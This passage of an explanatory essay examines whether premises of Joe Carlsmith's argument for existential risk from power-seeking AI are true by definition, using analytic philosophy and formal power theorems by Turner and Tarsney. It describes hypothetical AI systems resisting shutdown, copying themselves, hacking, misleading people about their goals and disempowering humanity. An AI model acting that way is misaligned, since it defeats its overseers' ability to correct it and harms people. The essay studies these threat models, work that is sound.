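# Whether premises of power-seeking AI risk arguments become true by definition

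## What does the power-seeking argument say, and how does it define its terms?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. One of the best-known arguments for taking this risk seriously is that AI systems might seek power. An AI system that plans towards a goal has some reason to gain money, computing resources, influence and protection from interference, because these help with most goals. If people build very capable systems of this sort, and the systems end up with goals that their designers did not intend, the systems might permanently take control of the world from humans.

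Critics most often address the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument. He wrote it as a report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and made a draft public in April 2021, noting that the views were his own. In 2022 he put a version on the preprint server arXiv, and in March of that year he summarised the report in a lecture, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. He later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection on the moral importance of the far future edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

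One of those editors is also a critic of the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls Carlsmith's version "a leading formulation" and aims his objections at it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has its own formulation, but an appendix compares its claims with Carlsmith's premises and warns that the two sets are not identical. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) puts the case more compactly, in three parts: AI agents tend by default to pursue power, developers will find it hard to remove that tendency reliably before deployment, and superhuman agents that seek power could do catastrophic harm. Carlsmith uses more steps so that people can see what each claim contributes and where exactly they disagree with him.

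### The six premises

The premises below are Carlsmith's, in plain words and with Thorstad's short labels. All concern the period up to 2070.

1. **Possibility.** It will become possible, and affordable, to build AI systems that are powerful, that plan, and that understand what power would do for them. (Carlsmith's name for these is "APS systems".)
2. **Incentives.** There will be strong incentives to build them.
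3. **Alignment Difficulty.** It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build APS systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. **Power-Seeking.** Some deployed APS systems will meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, and with high impact. As a rough mark for "high impact" Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage in total, in 2021 money.
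5. **Disempowerment.** Some of this power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe.** That will be an existential catastrophe.

The Alignment Difficulty premise is easy to misread. The premise is that safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones that look good enough to deploy. It could be false even if safe systems were very hard to build, provided that the unsafe ones were visibly unsafe and nobody wanted to release them. The people in charge might deploy an unsafe system because they don't know about the problem, or because they know and go ahead anyway.

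The other is Power-Seeking, whose threshold of a trillion dollars in damage is far short of the end of the world. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, so a trillion dollars is about six times that. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. Disempowerment is a separate premise because a reader can accept a trillion dollars of damage from AI systems and still think that people would contain the problem afterwards. Carlsmith thinks that such containment is a real possibility.

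Each premise is conditional on the ones before it. Incentives, for example, is the claim that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems *given that* it is possible and affordable to build them. Carlsmith sets things up this way because he wants to estimate how likely it is that all six premises are true together, and the chance of several things all being true is a product of conditional probabilities:

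P(1 to 6 all true) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5)

If he multiplied the plain, unconditional probabilities, he would be treating the premises as unrelated, and they are closely related. Take Power-Seeking. Somebody who hears it cold may think it unlikely, mostly because they doubt that anyone will build such systems at all. But those doubts belong to the earlier premises. Once a reader has granted that APS systems are feasible, that many people want them, and that the dangerous ones are much easier to make than the safe ones, a trillion-dollar failure becomes a good deal more likely, and Carlsmith says as much. (His own estimates multiplied out to about 5 percent in 2021, and he later raised the total to more than 10 percent.)

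The conditional form also determines how much each premise has to add to the ones before it, and this second use matters more for a question about definitions. Disempowerment, for example, already assumes that deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage, so it adds only that the damage grows into a permanent loss of control. Thorstad drops the conditions when he restates the premises, and says so in a footnote. His version is easier to read, but it makes each premise seem to claim more than it does in the original.

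The product covers only the futures in which all six premises hold. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, and a system that does not quite qualify as APS might still seek power. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, though he thinks the six premises cover most of what worries him.

### Which systems the argument is about

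"APS" stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Carlsmith's definition of each term differs somewhat from what an ordinary reader would guess.

A system has **advanced capability** if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at a high level. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system does not have to match humans at everything or be a superintelligence, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith set the bar low deliberately. He wanted a level of ability that a dangerous system would need to have, and he accepts that some systems above the bar will not be very threatening, alone or even in numbers. He also grants that the standard is imprecise, since the tasks that bring power change with society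 and technology.

**Agentic planning** means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. The standard case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. For Carlsmith, a system counts if it is close enough to a planner that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as one. It need not contain an explicit formula for its goal, maximise anything, plan all the time, or keep the same objectives from one situation to the next. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, counts because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. Thermostats and forest fires do not count. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count for that reason alone, because producing a plan is different from acting on one to promote an objective.

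A planner has **strategic awareness** if the model of the world it plans with is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping various forms of power over people and the physical environment. As a loose test, Carlsmith imagines asking the system what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. A strategically aware system could answer about as well as a human can, and it uses the same knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo plans very well but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. Knowledge that a system never uses in planning does not count, however good it is. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, so there will be borderline cases.

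The premise about incentives also uses "incentive" in a special sense. Ordinarily, saying that there is an incentive to build something suggests that somebody wants that thing. Carlsmith means something broader, which he explains with tables. Suppose people will pay well for tables, and the only cheap way to make one is out of flammable wood. Then, in his sense, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would be just as happy with a fireproof one. Similarly, if building APS systems is the cheapest way to make some useful product, there are incentives to build them, even if no buyer cares about planning or strategic awareness as such. Carlsmith also allows that these properties could appear as unplanned by-products of training, but he puts most weight on the simpler idea that planning and a good understanding of the world are useful for a lot of the work people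 want done.

### What counts as misaligned

The remaining definitions concern what can go wrong, and Carlsmith bases them on the intentions of a system's designers. He leaves "intended" vague, but assumes that lying, stealing money, harming people and resisting a legitimate shutdown are generally unintended. He also counts a power grab as unintended when a designer thinks it quite likely and deploys the system anyway, though he admits that this is not especially principled. A system that faithfully carries out a criminal designer's wishes is not misaligned in Carlsmith's sense, whatever harm it does.

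**Misaligned behaviour** is, in the wording that Thorstad quotes, "unintended behavior that arises specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives." The word "objectives" separates misalignment from incompetence. Suppose a designer wants an AI system to make money on the stock market, and the system loses money because it is wrong about whether a certain share will rise or fall. This behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, because the system was trying to do what the designer wanted. In his lecture, Carlsmith drew the same line with an employee. One who gives a bad presentation has failed at the job, while one who finds a clever way to steal from the company may be very competent but is trying to do the wrong thing.

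He concedes that he has no rigorous way to tell whether a failure comes from a system's objectives or from something else, such as a false belief, and relies on the intuitive distinction. He says that, if necessary, one could stop talking about alignment and refer only to unintended or catastrophic behaviour.

Much misaligned behaviour has no bearing on the fate of humanity. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers intend it to supply both town A and town B, but because of a problem with its objectives, it sends electricity only to town A in certain kinds of storm. This behaviour is misaligned and may be very harmful to the people of town B, but the system isn't trying to become more powerful or to keep the power it has.

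In a different version of the story, the system hacks into other computers to better work out how to keep town A supplied, or it resists when the engineers try to take it off the grid. Both are examples of **misaligned power-seeking**, which means active efforts by an AI system to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps a wide range of agents pursue a wide range of objectives. His examples of power-seeking include copying oneself to other machines, getting money without permission, misleading people about one's goals, and manipulating politics.

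Misaligned power-seeking is still a broad category that includes small offences as well as large ones, and Carlsmith says that not all of it is worrying as an existential risk. One of his examples is a police robot that pins down the wrong person but otherwise does as humans tell it. He chose not to narrow the term further.

### Full and practical alignment

Carlsmith distinguishes two standards for counting a system as safe in the relevant way, which differ in the range of situations they cover. An "input" here is any information that reaches the system through the channels its designers meant it to use.

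A system is *fully* aligned if it would not behave in a misaligned way on any physically possible input, however improbable. Tampering with the system's insides does not count as an input. Carlsmith compares this to how we do not expect a soldier's loyalty to survive arbitrary brain surgery. A system is *practically* aligned if it does not behave in a misaligned way on any input it will actually receive. Carlsmith also defines a narrower form of each standard, marked "PS", that concerns only power-seeking.

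| | On every physically possible input | On the inputs it will in fact receive |
|---|---|---|
| No misaligned behaviour at all | Fully aligned | Practically aligned |
| No misaligned power-seeking | Fully PS-aligned | Practically PS-aligned |

The grid system shows that a system can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. In its original form it is not fully aligned, because it would cut off town B in some storms. If no such storm ever comes, it is still practically aligned. And as long as it never tries to gain or keep power, on any input, it is fully PS-aligned, even if such storms come every winter and town B loses electricity.

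The argument uses the weakest of these four standards, practical PS-alignment, which favors the optimist. A system can meet it without sharing human values or being trustworthy in every imaginable situation. Its designers have to get its objectives right for some range of inputs and then keep it within that range. The wider the range, the less they have to control the system's inputs. They can also limit its capabilities or monitor it closely. The systems in Alignment Difficulty that would seek power in unintended ways once in use are those that fail even this standard. Carlsmith thinks full PS-alignment would be very hard to achieve, but he is much less sure that practical PS-alignment would be.

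### Why he defines the terms so closely

Carlsmith specifies agentic planning and strategic awareness because the reasoning about the usefulness of power applies only to some systems. More computing power would help AlphaGo win at Go, but AlphaGo cannot represent that fact or act on it. The usefulness of power affects what a system does only if the system has objectives that power would serve, chooses its actions by planning towards those objectives, and knows enough about the world to notice that power would help. A system with both properties meets these conditions. Carlsmith also requires advanced capability, because a weak system's attempt to gain power would pose little threat.

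The argument focuses on power-seeking rather than misalignment in general for a similar reason. A system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its present position allows, and it will not resist correction. In his lecture, Carlsmith compared AI with older kinds of accident. A crashed plane stays where it fell, and radioactive contamination does not resist being cleaned up. A misaligned system that seeks power might try to stop people from correcting it, and it might be smarter than they are.

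He does not claim that his concepts are perfect. He says that confusion about notions like planning and agency is one of the most likely ways for arguments of this kind to mislead.

Critics say that some of the argument's premises are true by definition when Carlsmith's definitions replace the defined terms, and so give no information about how AI systems will behave. They also say that a word like "misaligned" may have a weak sense that makes one premise easy to accept, while later premises need a much stronger sense.

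## What makes a premise true by definition, and how can one tell?

A critic who calls a premise true by definition means that the meanings of its words alone make it true, so nobody could learn anything about the world from it. Philosophers call such statements *analytic* and have long argued about whether any exist, but a premise whose key words come with stated definitions is fairly easy to check.

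### Analytic and synthetic statements

*The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples "All pediatricians are doctors" and "All pediatricians are rich". The first is *analytic*. Anyone who knows that "pediatrician" means a doctor who specialises in children can tell that it is true without a survey. The second is *synthetic*, because its truth depends on how the world is as well as on what the words mean. To check it, one would have to find out what pediatricians earn.

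The logician Gottlob Frege made the idea more exact in 1884. For him, a statement is analytic if it is a logical truth, or if it becomes one when definitions replace the defined words. Replacing "pediatrician" with its definition turns "All pediatricians are doctors" into "All doctors who specialise in children are doctors". This is a logical truth, meaning that it stays true whatever one substitutes for words like "doctor" and "children". "All cats that chase mice are cats" has the same form and is also true.

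A statement can be obvious without being analytic. "There have been black dogs" is about as certain as anything people believe, but it is synthetic, and one can easily imagine a world in which every dog was brown. It is much harder to say what someone who claimed to imagine a married bachelor would be imagining. A premise about AI might likewise seem trivial only because it is plainly true, and still be a claim about the world.

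### Quine's objection

The best-known attack on the analytic-synthetic distinction is the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). Quine accepts logical truths such as "No unmarried man is married", but he questions the analyticity of sentences like "No bachelor is married", which become logical truths only when one replaces a word with its synonym. To explain what makes these sentences analytic, one must first explain what makes two expressions synonymous.

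Quine argues that dictionaries don't help because a lexicographer only records that people already use two expressions alike. Another suggestion is that two expressions are synonymous if one can swap them in any sentence without making a true sentence false. But "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may well apply to the same animals, and in a simple enough language one could then swap them everywhere, though they differ in meaning. The test can distinguish them only if the language has a word like "necessarily", since creatures with a heart necessarily have a heart but don't necessarily have a kidney. In the sense this requires, "necessarily" applies only to analytic statements, so the test relies on the concept of analyticity that it was supposed to explain.

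Quine also argues that people can't test a statement against experience in isolation from their other beliefs. If a thermometer reading contradicts a theory, a scientist can give up the theory, decide that the thermometer was badly calibrated, or doubt the physics behind its design. Quine extends this to all beliefs. People can keep any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs, and they may have reason to revise any statement, including a law of logic. On this view, no class of statements is safe from all possible evidence.

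Many philosophers remain unconvinced. Paul Grice, P. F. Strawson and Hilary Putnam replied that people draw the distinction easily and that it is unlikely to be baseless.

The charge against Carlsmith's argument does not depend on who is right, because Quine exempts one type of definition. When a writer introduces a new expression purely as an abbreviation, the writer makes it synonymous with its definition. Quine calls this "a really transparent case of synonymy created by definition." If someone announces that "schmuncle" will mean an unmarried uncle (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article's example), anyone who hears this can see that schmuncles are uncles.

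Carlsmith's "APS system" and "practically PS-aligned" are abbreviations in this sense. People already used the words "power" and "misaligned" before he defined them, so his definitions of these are closer to what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called *explication*, which keeps the clearest uses of a familiar word and sharpens the rest. Quine thinks the purpose of an explication still depends on the word's earlier use. But he grants that a writer who settles on one sharpened definition makes the word and the definition synonymous "by fiat". So a reader may hold Carlsmith to his stated definitions throughout his text. Whether his definition of "power" matches what most people mean by the word matters only if a premise relies on the ordinary meaning.

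In later work Quine limited even this concession. He argued that a stipulation creates a truth when somebody makes it, but that the sentence does not keep a special status once it is part of a working theory. If Newton had stipulated F = ma as the definition of force, whether physicists went on accepting it would still have depended on how well the rest of mechanics worked. On this view, stipulation does not secure permanent truths. But checking an argument only requires the definitions to stay the same from the first premise to the conclusion.

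### Two requirements on a definition

Logicians traditionally ask two things of a stipulative definition, and *Definitions* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets them out formally. Let L be a language, and let L+ be L with a new word and its definition added.

- **Eliminability:** for every sentence of L+, there is a sentence of L that one can prove, using the definition, to be equivalent to it.
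- **Conservativeness:** if one can prove a sentence of L with the help of the definition, one can also prove it without the definition.

Eliminability guarantees that people can always say the same thing without the new word. Conservativeness guarantees that they cannot use the definition to prove anything new in the old vocabulary. In the article's example, nobody should be able to establish anything new about the moon by stipulation alone.

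A badly built definition can break these rules. Suppose someone stipulates that a number x is G if and only if x is greater than y and less than 10, without saying what y is. Then 5 is G if y is 1, but not if y is 7. Anyone who accepts the stipulation for every y can therefore prove a contradiction, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every sentence.

Defining a name also requires a proof that exactly one thing fits the definition. There is no largest prime, so someone who wrote "let N be the largest prime number" without this proof could go on to "prove" all sorts of things about N.

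### The substitution test

These requirements give a test for premises. By eliminability, any premise that contains a defined word has an equivalent in the old vocabulary. One finds it by replacing the word with its definition, then doing the same for any defined words in that definition. By conservativeness, the definition cannot have helped to establish the rewritten sentence. If the rewritten sentence is a logical truth, the premise made no claim about the world. Otherwise, the writer has to support its claim with evidence or, if the claim is moral, with moral argument.

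Suppose a town's tree officer writes a report in which a tree counts as *hazardous* if it is more than 20 metres tall and stands within 10 metres of a house. The report contains these three sentences.

| Sentence | After substitution | Remaining claim |
|---|---|---|
| Every hazardous tree stands within 10 metres of a house. | Every tree that is over 20 metres tall and within 10 metres of a house stands within 10 metres of a house. | None |
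| Elm Road has a hazardous tree. | Elm Road has a tree that is over 20 metres tall and within 10 metres of a house. | A fact that anyone can check with measuring equipment |
| Every hazardous tree will damage a house within ten years. | Every tree that is over 20 metres tall and within 10 metres of a house will damage a house within ten years. | A forecast about storms, roots and rot |

The forecast about damage sounds nearly trivial in its original wording, because people ordinarily call a tree hazardous when they expect it to hurt somebody or break something. After the substitution, it is a bold prediction and probably false.

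The test shows that a premise is definitional more reliably than it shows that a premise is not. If the rewritten sentence is a logical truth, the premise is definitional. But a sentence that is not a logical truth can still be analytic because of its ordinary, undefined words, as with "If Holmes killed Sikes, then Sikes must be dead". So if the rewritten sentence is not a logical truth, it helps to try to describe a situation in which it would be false. This is easy for the tree officer's forecast, which would be false if a healthy oak stood next to a house for ten years and never dropped a branch. Quine's doubts do apply to this extra check, since it relies on what ordinary words mean. The check will be hardest for words like "objective" and "intended", whose application Carlsmith leaves partly to intuition.

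### Four things the charge can mean

The simplest version of the charge is that a premise is wholly definitional. Such a premise becomes a logical truth, whatever else one believes, once the defined term is replaced with its definition. For example, "every hazardous tree stands near a house" is wholly definitional if the definition of "hazardous" includes standing near a house.

A premise can also be true by definition given an earlier premise. Suppose the officer first reports a 25-metre tree standing 6 metres from a house on Elm Road, and then adds the premise that Elm Road has a hazardous tree. The second premise is a claim about the world and could have been false, but anyone who accepts the measurements has already accepted it. To detect this, one can combine the premises into "if the measurements are right, then Elm Road has a hazardous tree" and apply the test to that sentence. Carlsmith's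 six premises are especially open to this version of the charge because each is conditional on the ones before it. A premise that followed from the earlier ones by definition would have a conditional probability of 1.

Sometimes the complaint is that a word changes its sense between premises, which is equivocation. Suppose the officer argues that Elm Road has a hazardous tree and that the council has a duty to remove hazardous trees, so the council has a duty to remove this one. The first premise is true in the officer's special sense, in which any tall tree near a house is hazardous. The second is plausible because the reader hears "hazardous" in its everyday sense. If both premises use the special sense, the council has a duty to remove every tall tree near a house, which most residents would dispute. If both use the everyday sense, somebody has to inspect the tree and find it dangerous.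 The argument is valid on either reading, but one premise needs support that the officer hasn't given. Neither premise is true by definition, so this complaint is really about missing evidence.

Finally, a definition can contain an unstated assumption that something exists. Suppose the officer writes "let the culprit be the tree that cracked the wall of number 12" and then discusses the culprit's height and age. The officer is now assuming that exactly one tree cracked the wall, although the cause may have been a leaking pipe. The name "Jack the Ripper" raises the same issue. Somebody who introduces it for "the man who murdered" certain victims can safely conclude only that *if* one man committed all the murders, Jack the Ripper committed them. The most famous disputed case is Anselm's medieval proof of the existence of God, whose key step is a definition of "God".

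Definitions of general terms do not carry this assumption. The officer can define "hazardous tree" even if the town has no such trees, and Carlsmith can define "APS system" even if nobody ever builds one. He claims in a separate premise that such systems will be possible. Readers still have to watch for phrases like "the system's objectives", which presuppose that the system has objectives.

### When people disagree only about words

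The substitution test needs a stated definition. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers gives a method that works without one. He starts with a story that William James told in 1907. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. The people who argue about this agree on where the man and the squirrel were at every moment.

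Chalmers tests whether a dispute is merely verbal by barring the disputed word and asking whether the two sides can still state something they disagree about. The remaining disagreement has to be real, and settling it has to settle at least part of the original dispute. People who argue about whether a defendant is a murderer can give up the word and still disagree about whether he used the knife. But if people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet give up the word "planet", they may find they no longer disagree about Pluto.

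If a word has two rival definitions, Chalmers replaces it with two new words. In the debate about free will, "freedom₁" might be the ability to do what one wants, and "freedom₂" the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. The two sides can then ask whether they disagree about anything further, such as whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. Using separate words also exposes equivocation. If the tree officer had to write "hazardous₁" for tall trees near houses and "hazardous₂" for trees that are likely to do harm, the gap in the argument about the council's duty would be obvious.

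Chalmers admits an exception. If a language had only one moral word, "good", barring it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. He thinks such cases are rare in English and concern only very basic concepts. He also recommends barring words to examine one person's thesis, even without an opponent, so one could ask Carlsmith to state his premises without the word "misaligned". This could clarify a premise even if everyone already understood the word the same way.

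### Persuasive definitions

A choice of word can influence readers even when everyone agrees on the facts. Chalmers notes that calling an act "torture" or "terrorism" may greatly affect people's attitude to it. In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), the philosopher Charles Stevenson described how definitions can exploit this. In a persuasive definition, a writer gives a familiar word a new or more precise meaning, but the word keeps its old emotional force, so the audience's approval or disapproval moves to a new object. Stevenson allows that a writer may do this unconsciously, in a passage reproduced in ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*.

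Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, borrows a comic example from the novelist Aldous Huxley, in which the brewers' trade papers praise "true temperance", meaning a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner. Someone who drinks this much then gets the credit that people usually give to those who drink little or nothing.

Persuasive definitions can be honest. Aberdein accepts Gandhi's definition of victory, on which the defeated side must not hate the victor, because it suggests an argument for using the word that way. He also warns that an accusation of dishonesty is easier to make than to rebut, so innocent writers need a way to answer it. He says they should state the theory behind the new definition and justify it to people who use the word differently. In particular, they should explain why they gave an old word a new meaning instead of inventing a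 new word.

The tree officer could meet this standard with records showing that tall trees near houses cause most of the damage in the town. Without such records, calling the trees "hazardous" expresses an alarm that the measurements don't justify. Carlsmith meets much of the standard, since he states his definitions openly, explains why he chose them, and offers to do without the word "alignment". But "misaligned power-seeking" still sounds frightening, even when it refers to a police robot that has pinned down the wrong person.

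### Why a definitional step is not a fault in itself

Every valid proof contains steps that add no new facts, and many of these only apply a definition. For example, the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even applies the definition of an even number as 2 times some whole number.

1. Suppose that a and b are even.
2. By the definition of "even", a = 2j and b = 2k for some whole numbers j and k.
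3. So a + b = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k).
4. Since j + k is a whole number, a + b is even, again by the definition.

Step 2 replaces the word with its definition, and step 4 puts the word back. Nobody thinks this makes the proof worse. In any valid argument, the sentence "if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true" holds by logic and the meanings of the words, so objecting to all such steps would mean objecting to deduction itself.

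People can also learn from definitions, although definitions prove no new facts. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, who tried to derive mathematics from logic, wrote that a definition may contain an analysis of a common idea and so "express a notable advance" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*). Frege's definition of number, for example, is so elaborate that a person can think about numbers for a lifetime without thinking of that definition.

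A definitional step is a fault when a writer presents it as a discovery about the world, or when the argument needs evidence at that point and the writer supplies only a definition. The proof about even numbers needs no evidence. But the town council wants to know whether its trees will damage houses, and it cannot learn this from any definition of "hazardous", because definitions are conservative. Carlsmith's conclusion is also a forecast, so although some of his premises may be definitional, they cannot all be.

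## Is it true by definition that power is useful to an AI?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that an AI system with flawed objectives will generally have a reason to seek power, since power would help it achieve them. He writes that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, and that "it is so almost by definition."

In a footnote, he defines power roughly as whatever helps many agents pursue many objectives in their environment. Substituting this into "Power is useful to many agents" gives "The type of thing that helps many agents pursue many objectives is useful to many agents", which we can know without studying AI.

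But the argument depends on a claim about AI systems. The same substitution turns "Power is useful to this AI system" into "What helps many agents with many objectives will help this AI system with its objectives", which could be false. Fluent English helps many people with many aims, but it does nothing for a hermit who wants to be left alone. So Carlsmith's "almost" is accurate, because his definition guarantees that power is widely useful but not that it is useful to a particular system.

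The definition also identifies power only by its role, so one has to look at the environment to find out which things count as power. Cigarettes can count as power in a prison but not outside.

### Gallow's objection

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks some definitions of power make its usefulness too easy to prove. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires nobody knows, and considers the thesis that power, technology and resources would probably be useful to her as means to her ends. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without any drawbacks, the thesis is true by definition, because such an ability would help Sia pursue her ends and couldn't leave her worse off.

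Gallow says that birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena would also be useful in this sense, if an AI could have them without giving anything up. That doesn't show that superintelligent robots will wave candles or dance.

He adds that power in this sense is relative to the agent's ends. If people don't know what Sia wants, they don't know what would count as power for her, and they have no reason to think that she can gain it only if humanity loses some.

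Carlsmith's definition differs slightly from the one Gallow attacks, because it does not mention costs and refers to the objectives of many agents, not only Sia's. Birthday candles do not count as power under it, since they help with very few objectives. Defining power as whatever serves most agents' ends lets people say something about what it is, but they can no longer be certain that Sia has any use for it. That would be certain if power were defined as whatever serves Sia's own ends, but power might then turn out to be almost anything.

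Another common definition equates power with having more options. Carlsmith likes this way of thinking, and says "options-seeking" might have less misleading connotations than "power-seeking". Gallow doubts that more options are always useful, and doesn't call their usefulness a tautology. More options take longer to consider, and it can be rational to prefer a short list that somebody else has picked. An agent's neighbours may also resent it for having many more options than they do. An agent could reasonably decide that the extra options aren't worth these drawbacks.

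### Power as the average of what an agent can achieve

Carlsmith's footnote refers readers to Alexander Turner's work for a more formal definition. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from the informal idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives a person power because it helps with many goals, and someone tied to a chair has little power because they can't achieve most goals.

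They formalize this with a Markov decision process, a standard model from machine learning. The agent is in one of a finite number of states, and its actions move it from state to state. A *reward function* R represents a goal by assigning a number to every state. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones. The *optimal value* V\*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total of reward that an agent with goal R can expect to collect starting from state s.

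Since nobody knows in advance which goal the agent will have, Turner and colleagues average over a probability distribution D of reward functions.

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over goals R drawn from D, of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent is already there and cannot change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ rescales the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

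A small railway illustrates the formula. An agent at Junction can travel to town A, B or C, and must then stay there forever. An agent at Terminus can only stay there. For each goal, every place gets a reward drawn independently at random between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

1. From Junction, the agent goes to whichever town has the highest reward. Call that reward r.
2. It collects r at every later step, so its discounted total is γr + γ²r + γ³r + …, which equals γr/(1 − γ).
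3. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r. The POWER of Junction is therefore the average value of the largest of three random draws.
4. The largest of three draws is below some number x only if all three are, which has probability x³. The average that goes with this is 3/4. (For n draws it is n/(n + 1).)
5. From Terminus there is nothing to choose, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, which is 1/2.

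Junction has three reachable outcomes and scores 3/4, while Terminus has one and scores 1/2. Turner and colleagues give a similar example, in which a state with two lasting options scores 2/3 and a state representing shutdown scores 1/2.

An individual agent's rewards may differ from these averages. If the rewards are 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.8 for Terminus, the agent is better off at Terminus. Each of the four places is equally likely to have the highest reward, so Terminus is the best place to end up for one goal in four.

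If power means POWER, one version of the claim that power is useful is that agents with goals drawn from D do better, on average, from states with more POWER. Substituting the definition turns this into the claim that such agents can on average achieve more from the states from which they can on average achieve more, which has no content. The comparison between Junction and Terminus does have content, but it is mathematical, because it follows from the map of the railway and the choice of D.

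A state's POWER depends heavily on the choice of D. If D contains only one goal, which rewards being at Terminus and nothing else, then Terminus has a POWER of 1 and Junction has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues point out that one can similarly choose a D that gives the shutdown state the most POWER.

Turner and colleagues deal with this by shuffling rewards between states. For example, there are four goals that each give a reward of 1 to a single place (A, B, C or Terminus) and 0 to everything else. Junction has more POWER than Terminus for three of these goals, and less for the fourth. More generally, they prove that if the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, then for any D, at least as many shuffled versions of D give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less.

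This theorem doesn't depend on picking a convenient D, but it counts every shuffled version equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some versions may be more likely than others in practice. An engineer who trains a system to deliver parcels doesn't pick its goal by shuffling. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how often real training produces goals that favour Terminus.

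### Tarsney's definitions

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, replaces Turner's model with a more general one. In Tarsney's model, an agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, and ends at one of a finite set of outcomes. A *lottery* is an assignment of probabilities to outcomes, such as a 50 percent chance of A and a 50 percent chance of B. The agent's power in a given position depends on which lotteries it can bring about from there.

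Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which means it rates each outcome with a number and picks the lottery with the highest average rating. He calls an agent *random* if its ratings come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution doesn't favour any outcome over another in advance, it doesn't rule out any set of ratings, and it gives zero probability to agents that rate all outcomes the same. These conditions are meant to represent complete ignorance about what the agent wants.

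Suppose a random agent chooses between two positions, X and Y, and X gives more power on some definition. Power in that sense is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose X as Y, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to choose X, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses X with probability 1.

Tarsney's simplest definition of power is inclusion. Position X gives more power than Y if it offers every lottery available at Y and some others. He proves that power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. Suppose that an agent at Y gets outcome A, while an agent at X can have either A or B. Half of all random agents prefer B, ignoring ties, and they choose X. The other half prefer A, which they can get from either position, so the extra option neither helps nor hurts them and they toss a coin. In total, three quarters choose X.

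Interiority is a more demanding definition, on which the lotteries at X must extend beyond those at Y in every direction. Suppose that Y gives the agent outcomes A, B and C with a probability of one third each, while X lets it shift up to ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. At X, any agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes can make its favourite more likely and its least favourite less likely. Every such agent therefore prefers X, so power in this sense is absolutely convergent. Tarsney suggests that an all-purpose resource such as money, energy or computing power might work like this.

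Both definitions require X to offer everything that Y offers. Under a looser definition, permuted inclusion, X gives more power than Y if X's lotteries include a copy of Y's lotteries with some outcomes swapped for one another, plus some other lotteries. This lets us compare positions that lead to quite different outcomes, as in the railway example. But power in this sense is only weakly convergent, and Tarsney shows why with a case like the following.

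| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y, the only lottery | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| X, one available lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| X, another available lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If one swaps the labels A and B, Y's lottery becomes the first of X's, so X gives more power than Y. But the chance of C is the same everywhere, and the agent cares only about whether it prefers A or B. If it prefers A, it goes to Y. If it prefers B, it goes to X. A random agent is equally likely to do either, so X's extra option makes no difference at all. (Tarsney gets strict convergence back by requiring the relabelled copy to lie in the interior of X's lotteries.)

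### Are these theorems trivial?

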